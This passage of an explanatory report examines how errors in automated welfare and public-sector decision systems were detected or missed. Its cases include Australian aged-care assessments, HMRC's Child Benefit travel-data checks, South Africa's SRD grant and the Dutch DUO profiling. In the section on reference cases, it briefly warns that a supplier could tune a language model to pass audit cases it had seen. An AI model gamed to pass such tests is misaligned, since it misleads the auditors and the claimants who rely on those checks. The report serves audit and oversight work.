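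After a six-month investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had not followed two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that wrongly claimed debts from people on benefits. One called for plain explanations and published rules, and the other for a body to monitor automated decisions. The department answered that it had used the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 later assessments to develop the tool. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law.

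The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. The department only "noted" the recommendation. A Senate committee also called for overrides in November, according to Yesil Science's brief commentary *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), which adds that overrides alone would not repair the algorithm. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong, so the size of the problem is still unknown.

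### Did the department lose a sensor?

An agency can record staff disagreement with an algorithm without letting staff override it. The department could have banned overrides for consistency and still asked each assessor, before running the algorithm, which level they would have chosen, with no effect on funding. Across 180,000 assessments, disagreement in 2% of cases would have produced 3,600 objections from trained staff, more than four times the number of review requests. Staff would have recorded each objection on the day of the assessment, whether or not the older person was well enough to complain.

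The department did not collect data on how often delegates challenged the algorithm's result, and officials could not give senators a number when asked. The department did have reviews, complaints and its own monitoring of the algorithm's results, but correcting how the algorithm handled motor neurone disease still took seven months. If assessors had been recording their objections by diagnosis, a cluster around that disease might have been visible within weeks.

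The department could fairly object that assessors' preferred levels would be a biased measure. The old figures suggest that some assessors were generous, and a generous assessor would disagree with an accurate algorithm. A high rate of disagreement would therefore show where to look, but it would not prove that the tool was wrong. Re-deciding a sample of both disputed and undisputed cases could then establish whether the assessors or the tool had set the right level.

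Banning overrides may also have made the remaining data less reliable. HelloCare quotes online posts by aged care workers, one of whom described adjusting the answers to get a better result for the client. Such accounts are anecdotal, and nobody has measured how common this is. But an assessor who can't record an objection to the result has an obvious motive to change the inputs. The department then sees a case in which the assessor and the algorithm agree. If it refines the algorithm using those answers, it will be relying on data that overstates how frail people are.

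The evidence suggests that the department lost its most direct way of detecting errors in the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula is bad. A new review route for exceptional circumstances is due to open from January 2027. This could restore some of the department's ability to detect errors if it records every case that assessors try to send through the route, including those it rejects as not exceptional enough.

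## Small harms spread over many people

Overrides, appeals and near-miss reports all depend on someone thinking a case is worth the trouble. Some faults harm each person too little for anyone to think so. *Diffuse harm* is harm that is small or hard to trace for each person but large in total. Suppose a rounding fault makes the example agency underpay all 90,000 people whose claims it approves by £3 a month. Each person loses £36 a year, for a total of £3.24 million. The agency's error margin is still 3 percentage points, because it covers only wrongful refusals.

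Rare severe harm, such as an eviction after a wrongful refusal, is easier to detect because the victim is certain to notice it. Unequal treatment is a separate matter because it depends on who is harmed, not how badly. The rounding fault treats everyone alike, but if it affected only claimants with varying earnings, the harm would be both diffuse and unequal. A diffuse harm can also be severe for a few people. For example, a late payment that is a nuisance to most families may cause some to lose their homes.

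### Why small harms stay off the record

A person who loses £3 a month has little reason to complain. If it takes three hours to find the mistake, write a letter and chase the reply, a successful complaint recovers £36 in the first year, or £12 for each hour spent. Few people would even look for the mistake, because a payment that has always been £3 too low seems normal.

Official statistics can leave out small losses by design. SNAP's payment error rate for fiscal 2025 excluded errors below a $57 threshold, so a fault that cost every household $50 a month would not have changed the rate.

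People who stop applying after a wrongful refusal disappear from the data. Suppose that half of the 200 people whom the example agency wrongly refuses each year are repeat applicants, and the software makes the same mistake about them every time. If those 100 people stop applying, the agency will refuse 9,900 people the next year, 100 of them wrongly. The wrongful share of refusals will fall from 2% to about 1%, even though the 100 who gave up are no better off. No re-decision sample will include them.

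### HMRC's search for families who had moved abroad

HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. After a child's birth, it may not hear from the parents again until the child is 16, so it can go on paying for years after a family has left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find such families by comparing its records with Home Office data on airline passengers.

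The Home Office advised HMRC that this data could not establish where someone lived. It comes mainly from details passengers give before they travel, so a person who cancels a trip can appear to have left. Someone who flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin can appear never to have come back, because there are no passport checks on the Irish land border.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified those who seemed to have been away from the UK for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for evidence that the person still worked in the UK, and dropped the case if they found it. In the remaining cases, HMRC suspended payments and asked for proof of residence.

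HMRC judged the pilot a success because 61% of the pilot's enquiries ended with a finding that the claimant was ineligible, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. So 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot were eligible.

Three things had changed when HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025. The experienced staff were not yet available, and HMRC thought the employment check was too complicated for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, instead of a six-page one. Staff agreed both changes at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks. By accident, the Home Office data also now covered possible absences over five years instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.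 The share of claimants who matched the travel data was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC got no warning from that figure.

| | 2024 pilot | First rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed after an employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Eligible or removed, in total | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |
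| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| People whose payments HMRC suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Share of suspended people who were eligible or removed | 39% | 59% |

HMRC thinks the total share rose from 46% to 59% because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone, which lowered the standard of proof. The longer look-back may also have contributed, by bringing in people who had been away and returned. Moving the employment check does not explain the rise, because both figures include the people the check cleared. But moving it meant that 5,327 people lost their payments before anyone looked for their wages. HMRC could have predicted this from its own pilot, in which the check cleared 13% of matches. The same share of 23,794 is about 3,000 people.

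Simon Pilbrow, who works at Tesco, flew with his family from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day trip in 2023. Two years later HMRC stopped his Child Benefit and told him it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. A check limited to the previous 12 months of travel would not have covered the trip, and an employment check would probably have found his wages.

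### How HMRC noticed

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then opened several thousand a week. If it had paused in mid-September and run the employment check on 100 of the early cases, it would probably have cleared about 20 of them. It could then have fixed the process before suspending nearly 22,000 more people's payments.

Instead, HMRC relied on its usual indicators, such as the number of ineligible claims and the losses prevented. It did track phone calls, which rose from 4% of active enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. By mid-October it knew it had to act, and MPs and journalists were asking about the suspensions. Yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month.

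HMRC counted complaints for Child Benefit as a whole and saw no increase. The suspensions affected only about one family in 290, so even a large rise in complaints from those families could have been hard to see in the total.

HMRC then apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the employment check. By mid-November, HMRC had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments as a result of that check. It backdated payments whenever it confirmed eligibility.

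The harm came to light fairly quickly because HMRC had written to tell people that their money had stopped and why. In Northern Ireland, many families had made the same journey through Dublin, and one MP took up the cases of 14 of them. If people had instead lost £3 a month without explanation, no such pattern would have appeared.

### 22,500 calls and £3,200

HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from people in the first rollout between August 2025 and February 2026, almost one for every enquiry. Some people called more than once, and some callers were ineligible. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people compensation totalling £3,200, or about £63 each. In discussions with the National Audit Office about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation.

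Compensation is a poor measure of harm here because people had to ask for it and show that they had lost money or suffered distress. Only about one person was compensated for every 280 whom HMRC had confirmed eligible or removed after an employment check. An incident record based on compensation payments would therefore have that same low recording probability.

HMRC could not say how long eligible people had waited for their payments to restart or how many had received the 14-page letter, although it believed that most had. In January 2026 a Treasury minister told Parliament that HMRC could not fully separate the people cleared by employment checks from those who had sent evidence (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*).

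HMRC revised even its basic counts. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported 17,000 cases, which HMRC later cut to 13,700 because it had mistakenly included cases it never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The same correction raised the number of people affected in Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800.

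HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told MPs that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. Both totals may include people who were wrongly classified. Some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible, because HMRC accepted confirmation by phone and its simpler employment check erred in claimants' favour. HMRC also ended the payments of people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up. The ineligible total rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, then fell by about 300 as people successfully challenged the decisions. The published totals do not show how many of the remaining 9,300 never replied.

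The National Audit Office's press release gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible people who lost payments. This figure appears to leave out everyone the employment check cleared, even though they also lost their payments.

### HMRC's reasons and its second attempt

HMRC had expected to investigate some eligible people. In its assessment before the rollout, it estimated that they would make up less than 1% of recipients and face a "small additional administrational burden". It preferred this to asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. HMRC suspended payments immediately because it had done so in similar small exercises and most of the pilot's enquiries had found ineligible claims. It says the legislation allows it to suspend payments when eligibility is in doubt, so the suspensions were not necessarily unlawful.

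HMRC also told MPs that it does not automate decisions to end entitlement, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). Staff opened the enquiries and judged the evidence. But without the employment check, they suspended payments based on little more than the data match, so the software still strongly influenced those decisions.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross, although it had assumed £128 million for the first year. After the pilot, it had projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects the five-year savings to be lower than planned.

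The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. HMRC restored the early employment check, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. At first a separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to ask whether they had understood the forms.

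By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout. The comparison is premature because ineligible cases tended to close later in the first rollout, when only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 41% two months later. The final share in the second rollout could therefore be well above half, which would be good evidence of better targeting if it did not come mainly from people who failed to reply. HMRC is also considering a longer look-back period to recover some of the lost savings, this time with a check that the absence did not come before the claim.

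### Measuring the total

The simplest measure of diffuse harm is the number of people affected multiplied by the average loss. HMRC could not calculate the average wait, but its weekly and monthly totals allow a rough estimate. The average opening date for enquiries was around 7 October 2025. HMRC had confirmed three-quarters of the eligible people by mid-November, and nearly all by the end of February. If eligible people's enquiries opened at the same pace as everyone else's, they went without Child Benefit for about seven weeks on average.

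For 14,400 families, that comes to about 100,000 weeks without payment. The average family that receives Child Benefit has 1.7 children and gets about £40 a week at 2026–27 rates, so eligible families waited for about £4 million in total. They eventually received the money, so this income was delayed rather than lost. An agency should report the delay in days as well as money, and show how many people had the longest waits, because a family can borrow for two weeks more easily than for five months.

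Backdating does not make up for the time people spend proving they are eligible. HMRC asked for travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the school and a summary from the family's doctor. If each of the roughly 9,000 eligible people whom the employment check did not clear spent three hours on this, they would have lost 27,000 hours in total. At £12 an hour, that time would be worth £324,000, about a hundred times the compensation that HMRC paid.

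The figure of three hours is a guess, which HMRC could replace with an estimate from a survey. If the time people spent had a standard deviation of three hours, 400 randomly chosen people would be enough to estimate the average to within about 20 minutes. The sample should be drawn from everyone HMRC made a decision about, not just those who phoned. HMRC could also ask whether people had borrowed money or would hesitate to claim again. People who never replied to HMRC's letters will be the hardest to reach, so surveyors would have to put extra effort into finding them.

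An agency should count abandoned claims separately from refusals and proven fraud. Abandoned claims include unfinished applications and cases where someone loses a payment because they didn't answer a letter. A count of non-replies doesn't distinguish people who have moved abroad from people who found the form too daunting.

Linked administrative data could help to tell them apart. HMRC could take a random sample of families who lost Child Benefit after not replying, and check whether their children were still enrolled at a UK school. It would need a legal basis for the check and should use the results only for statistics, because acting on this second data match could also cause eligible families to lose the benefit.

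Results by region would have shown that the problem was worst in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 people HMRC investigated (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Because Northern Ireland accounted for only 3.5% of the enquiries, leaving it out changes the national share of eligible people by about one percentage point.

### Estimating harm that is on nobody's list

HMRC had a list of everyone whose payments it had suspended, but no such list exists for wrongful refusals. *Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate the size of a hidden population from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

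Suppose that the 40 people who realise the example agency has wrongly refused them all complain, and the agency confirms the mistakes. A local advice agency goes through its own files from the same year, mostly about debt and rent, and finds 30 people with wrongful refusals. Six people are on both lists. The estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the overlap:

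40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

Six of the 30 people in the advice agency's files had complained, which suggests that about a fifth of wrongly refused people complain. The 40 complaints therefore imply 200 wrongful refusals, which is the true number at launch. The two lists together contain only 64 people.

The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. By chance alone, the overlap will fall between 3 and 9 about nine times in ten. An overlap of 3 gives an estimated total of 400, and an overlap of 9 gives 133.

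A more serious problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, so that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Here is what happens if they aren't:

| How the lists are related | People on both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 200 | 200 |
| Advisers help people to complain | 12 | 100 | 200 |
| People who complain no longer need an adviser | 3 | 400 | 200 |

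Advisers often help people to complain, and confident people are more likely both to complain and to seek advice, so the estimate will tend to be too low. It will also miss people who have no chance of being on either list, perhaps because they speak little English or have stopped dealing with officials. A third list, such as one from MPs' offices, would help to show how strongly the first two depend on each other, but it would not include people who avoid all three.

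Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If clerks fail to recognise two of the six people who appear on both lists because of a misspelled name or a new address, the estimated total rises from 200 to 300. Both lists must also contain only confirmed wrongful refusals, since counting every complaint as an error would inflate the estimate.

Because of these weaknesses, capture-recapture cannot replace re-deciding 400 refusals. But a charity or an ombudsman could do it without the agency's files, if the organisations holding the lists could lawfully compare them. An estimate of 200 for an agency that had recorded no incidents would be a good reason to demand a proper sample.

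### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In South Africa, database checks may have wrongly excluded people on a far larger scale. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020, pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. Under rules from April 2022, people could apply only online, and the results of automated checks on bank accounts and government databases were in many cases final. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a bank deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or money received for somebody else.

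The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. The rules changed, and some people may have found work or not applied, so the fall does not measure wrongful refusals. Each person wrongly excluded would lose R370 a month, which is a small sum to a government but not to someone with no other income. For every million eligible people left out, the total loss would be about R4.4 billion a year.

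The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down several of the rules, including those that authorised the automated checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold and gradually increase the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by late November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

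According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the two organisations told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate, meaning wrongful exclusions, and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed. Both figures come from one side of the case. If they are right and cover similar decisions, appeals correct almost none of the errors. This would happen if an appeal only repeated the original check, because the same deposit would give the same result. The 99% rejection rate alone is much weaker evidence, since a system that made very few mistakes could also reject nearly all appeals. Reviewers could test which explanation is right by picking a few hundred refusals at random and asking each applicant where the deposits came from.

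Such a sample would still leave out people who could not apply online. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether people too poor to buy a mobile phone should have to buy one. The Treasury replied to the wider case that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That argument concerns how many people the state can afford to support, and does not justify refusing people who already qualify under the existing rules.

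### Are small harms a fair price for preventing fraud?

Any check that finds ineligible claimants will also trouble some eligible ones. HMRC had a good argument for accepting this, because a targeted check can cause less total harm than a universal check or no check at all. If all 6.9 million families had to spend ten minutes a year confirming that they still lived in the UK, it would take them 1.15 million hours, more than forty times the 27,000 hours assumed above for the first rollout. Child Benefit also loses about £270 million a year to fraud and error, and that loss is spread over taxpayers in amounts too small for them to notice.

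That argument supports using travel data, but not the way HMRC used it in 2025, which should be compared with a more careful version of the same exercise. An early employment check would have spared about 5,300 people a suspension and still left nearly all the ineligible claims to investigate. Giving everyone a month's notice would have cost more, because HMRC would have paid ineligible claimants for another month. Those payments would have come to about £1.6 million (9,300 families at £40 a week), some of which HMRC might have recovered, compared with the £60 million the first rollout saved.

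The losses also fall on families who have done nothing wrong, while the savings go to all taxpayers. A seven-week gap in payments does the most harm to families with no money set aside, but adding up the losses in pounds treats £280 as the same harm to every family. An agency that wants to defend such a trade-off should therefore set limits in advance on both the total loss and how long an eligible person may go without payment.

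HMRC's return of 14 to 1 compares the fraud and error it prevents with its own spending, and leaves out claimants' time and delayed income. Including these costs would probably not have changed the decision to go ahead, since even £5 million is small compared with £60 million of savings. But if HMRC had estimated them in May 2025, the staff at the workshop would have had a figure to weigh against the convenience of dropping the employment check.

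## Audits that find drift and audits that miss it

HMRC had suspended thousands of payments before it learned of its mistake from phone calls, MPs and journalists. An *audit* is a planned examination of a system against a stated standard, so it does not depend on anyone complaining. But an auditor can find only departures from the standard, not faults in it. Five kinds of audit are useful for decision systems, and they differ mainly in what counts as the right answer.

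### Checking decisions against the coded rule

In a routine quality check, a reviewer samples finished cases, confirms the facts on file and works out what the software's own rules require. The reviewer needs the case files and a list of those rules, but not the program's code or a lawyer. This finds misread payslips, as well as patches that make the software depart from its documented rules.

Suppose the example agency's software refuses anyone with a monthly income above £1,200, which was the legal limit at launch. A new law raises the limit to £1,250, and nobody updates the software.

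| Monthly income | What the software does | What the coded rule requires | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,190 | Pays | Pay | Pay |
| £1,230 | Refuses | Refuse | Pay |
| £1,300 | Refuses | Refuse | Refuse |

The software follows its coded rule in all three cases, so it passes the check. Suppose a new law makes the coded limit out of date, as in the earlier example, and this adds 300 wrongful refusals a year to the 200 caused by misread facts. In a sample of 400 refusals, the checker will find about 8 with misread facts and approve about 12 that rely on the old limit. The agency will report an error rate of 2%, the same as at launch, although the true rate is now 5%. A larger sample would only make the agency more confident in the wrong figure. Australia's quality checks missed the unlawful cancellations for the same reason.

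### Tracing rules to the law

To find the outdated limit, an auditor can list every rule in the software and look for the legal provision behind each one. The auditor should then look for the rule that carries out each provision, because the law may require a step that the software lacks. This takes the code or a complete list of rules, and a lawyer and a programmer working together.

Tracing reveals outdated rules and patches without a legal basis, but not whether staff gather the right facts or review the software's output properly. It is also of limited use for a learned score, since no statute specifies how much weight a model should give to a claimant's age.

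An auditor can also compare individual decisions with the law. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022) reports that judges in California overturn more than half of the unemployment decisions that workers appeal, compared with less than a quarter in other states. The office read several denials and found one that staff had justified with a forecast that employment in the worker's occupation would fall by 0.9%, although state law requires only that a job market exists. The office proposed that the State Auditor and appeal judges check a random sample of denials against state law, because little was known about why the state denied claims.

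### Re-running reference cases

*Reference cases* are a fixed set of cases with known correct answers that the agency reruns after every change to the system or the law. Lawyers should write several around each boundary. For an income limit of £1,250, they might use otherwise identical claimants with incomes of £1,249, £1,250 and £1,251. They should also add a case for each confirmed wrongful decision, so that an old fault can't return unnoticed.

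The expected answers in a set of test cases must come from the law. Programmers sometimes use the software's current output instead. This shows whether a patch has changed anything, but it counts existing errors as correct. When the law changes, the lawyers should update the answers before anyone updates the software, and some cases should then fail. If every case still passes, either the set doesn't cover the change or nobody has updated the answers.

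If a rule engine fails a case it used to pass, that one failure proves that something has changed. A language model can give different answers to the same case, so the agency has to run each case several times. It should also keep the cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the model to pass them.

Comparisons are more sensitive when they use the same cases before and after an update. Suppose a model gets 12 of 400 cases wrong before an update and 20 of 400 wrong after it. If the two samples were separate, a rise that large would happen by chance almost one time in ten. Now suppose the agency used the same 400 cases both times and found that the update corrected one error and introduced nine new ones. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, at least nine of the ten changes would be for the worse only about 1% of the time.

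The Dutch probation service used a tool called Oxrec to estimate the risk of reoffending. Justice inspectors found that since 2018 the service had been using the formula for convicted people on suspects, and the other way round, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The service used its algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year. Checking the tool against two reference cases, one convicted person and one suspect, with scores worked out by hand, would have exposed the swap as long as the two formulas gave them different scores.

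The inspectors also found that the tool relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. Reference cases would not have revealed this, because the scores calculated by hand would have come from the same Swedish formulas. An auditor could find that fault only by comparing the predictions with what Dutch offenders later did.

An auditor can run reference cases without using personal data, and a supplier can allow this without revealing how its model works. But a fixed set of cases can't reveal changes in who applies. It also bypasses the staff who collect facts and review the output, unless the agency plants the cases in their queue.

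### Comparing groups and testing from outside

An auditor can compare how often the system refuses or flags people in different groups, and how often those decisions are wrong. This requires data on everyone the system assessed and a way to tell which group each person belongs to. Repeating the comparison each year reveals changes in the population, such as a rise in the share of refusals that go to people whose earnings vary, but not a fault that affects every group equally.

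Outsiders can do some tests without the agency's cooperation, by submitting made-up applications or by requesting records under freedom of information law, as 1News did in New Zealand. If a made-up claimant with an income of £1,230 were refused, anyone who had read the new law would know the refusal was wrong. But a false benefit claim may be a crime, so testers need permission or a public eligibility calculator that uses the same rules. Made-up applications can prove that a fault exists but can't show how many people it affects, and official records contain only what staff entered.

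This table shows whether each of the five kinds of audit can detect each of the six ways a margin can shrink. "Sometimes" means the auditor will notice the problem only if it produces the kind of error or difference that the audit measures.

| How the margin shrinks | Check against coded rule | Tracing to the law | Reference cases | Group comparison | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The population changes | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
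| The law changes before the software | No | Yes | Yes, with updated answers | Sometimes | Yes |
| A supplier changes the model | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Managers remove a safeguard | Sometimes | Only if the law requires it | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Reviewers defer to the software | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Patches pile up | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

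None of the five reliably reveals a lost safeguard or reviewers who have stopped checking. Planted test cases are better for both.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who claimed it while living at home, DUO gave each recipient a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents generally scored higher. An employee then worked through the list and chose whom to investigate. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO used this profile from 2012 to 2023 and scored more than 350,000 students. DUO selected about 21,500 for checks between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance.

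The profile's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. In 2019, after a scandal over false fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly. It correctly concluded that the profile did not, because students' origin was not one of the criteria. DUO apparently did not consider indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at a disadvantage.

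Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had pointed out this risk to DUO. But two lawyers and a student had reported suspicions of ethnic profiling, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*.

Press scrutiny ended the use of the profile. In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students (98%) whom lawyers had helped in disputes with DUO had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample of those DUO checked, but a share that high still warranted investigation. The education minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had to stop using the profile immediately.

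DUO did not hold data on students' origin, so PwC, a consultancy the ministry hired to investigate, had to rely on migration statistics by postcode. For a better test, DUO sent Statistics Netherlands files on eight groups of recipients, including their citizen numbers. The statistics office linked the files to records of where the students and their parents were born. It returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for very small groups, so auditors could test for bias without learning any individual's origin.

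Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals to follow students through each step of the process. In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 recipients had a non-European background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table compares them with students of Dutch origin:

| Step | Relative likelihood for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
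| The profile rated the student high risk | 2.0 times |
| An employee selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The Ministerie van OCW memo *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024) acknowledged that the bias appeared stronger than PwC's work had suggested.

Much of the disparity arose after the profile had assigned risk scores, when employees chose which students to investigate. Among students rated high risk, employees were 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual employees. Its first report suggests a likelier cause was that staff had written instructions to look for students registered close to their parents. Students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but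 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit. DUO was in effect counting distance twice, first in the risk score and again in the manual selection. An audit of the software alone would have found the twofold disparity but missed the sixfold one.

Comparing hit rates, the share of visits that find misuse, is another common test, and it could even have cleared DUO. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have an unfounded visit. If most of the planned visits took place, inspectors must have found misuse in a larger share of their visits to this group. An auditor who looked only at hit rates might have concluded that DUO was, if anything, too lenient with these students.

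But hit rates depend on the inspectors' judgment, and students won one in four court cases, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Employees had also chosen whom to visit, so the results don't show how common misuse was in each group. DUO did check random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of them. Those samples contained only about 25 cases of misuse in total, too few to compare groups by origin.

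DUO could still have used those samples to spot problems with its profile. Algorithm Audit found that the samples gave no consistent support for using age or type of education, although some distances predicted misuse. The population was also changing. From 2015 new university students could no longer get the grant, and by 2019, 48% of the vocational students who received it had a non-European background. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority later found that DUO had chosen the criteria from "experience and common sense". Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* (2024) adds that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

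Many agencies would struggle to get this kind of help from a statistics office, so Holstege and colleagues tested a tool that looks for unequal treatment without data on origin. The tool repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics, then tests whether the clusters' outcomes differ on data it has not used before. The profile rated 50% of students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

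The match is encouraging but is weaker evidence than it seems. The tool grouped students by the same three characteristics that the profile used to score them, so large differences in risk ratings were almost inevitable. Statistics Netherlands, not the tool, supplied the link to origin. The researchers recommend the tool only as a starting point for human experts.

The government apologised in March 2024. That October a court ruled that evidence from indirectly discriminatory checks was invalid, and in November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. Some students had waited a decade for the compensation, which averages at most about €6,100 each.

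After stopping the profile, the minister told DUO to select students at random. A state commission has since advised the whole government to replace data-driven profiling with random or universal checks, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random selection removes this source of bias but finds misuse less often. In 2014 DUO found misuse in 38.9% of its targeted checks, nearly eleven times the rate in its random sample. Finding as many cases by random selection would take about eleven times as many checks, nearly all of them on students who had done nothing wrong. The advantage of targeting may be smaller than this, because courts often rejected DUO's findings.

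### Fraud flags in California

A review in California counted how many flagged people were genuine claimants, rather than comparing groups as the DUO audit did. It covered the 1.1 million claims that the state's employment department suspended in December 2020, after having nearly 10 million scored for signs of fraud. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's February 2022 budget report, the department gave no warning and required claimants to prove their identity through ID.me, an online service. About 600,000 succeeded, after several weeks without benefits.

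At least 55% of the flags were therefore wrong. The true share is probably higher, because not all of the other 500,000 had committed fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many people the department suspected had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond, and others may have given up. Following up a random sample of the 500,000 would have given a better estimate. The review also covered only flagged claims, so it could not show how much fraud the scores had missed among the other 9 million.

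In September 2020, three months before the mass suspension, a team appointed by the governor reported that staff found only one fraudulent claim for every 500 they picked out for closer review. The team recommended that the department support its fraud checks with evidence, including evidence of their effect on genuine claimants.

The Employment Development Department's own audit set an easier standard. State law requires the department to report each year on how well its fraud tools work. Its *Fraud Tools Assessment*, prepared with help from the consultancy Accenture, lists eight features of the scoring tool, such as a risk scorecard and street-level maps, and answers "Yes" to each. It describes a more useful test, which compares the tool's classifications with the department's final decisions, but includes no error rates.

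According to the assessment, the tool prevented 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020, although the department only started using it that December. At most about 500,000 of the suspended claims can have been fraudulent. The two counts may cover different claims, but the assessment doesn't define a prevented claim, and it omits the 600,000 genuine claims that were suspended.

The department also lacked full access to the tool because some information was proprietary. It planned to ask the supplier for better contract terms. Without full access, an agency can't trace the supplier's rules to the law, but it could still run reference cases.

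### What national audit offices have found

National audit offices can often examine systems that journalists and researchers cannot. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit studied nine government algorithms in detail and found that six did not meet its basic requirements.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit looked at AI more broadly. Its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 organisations had used or were using 433 AI systems, 167 of them still experimental. The organisations had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of the systems, and had published only 5% in the national algorithm register. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), Ewout Irrgang, speaking for the Court, said there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because a lower classification avoids strict EU rules.

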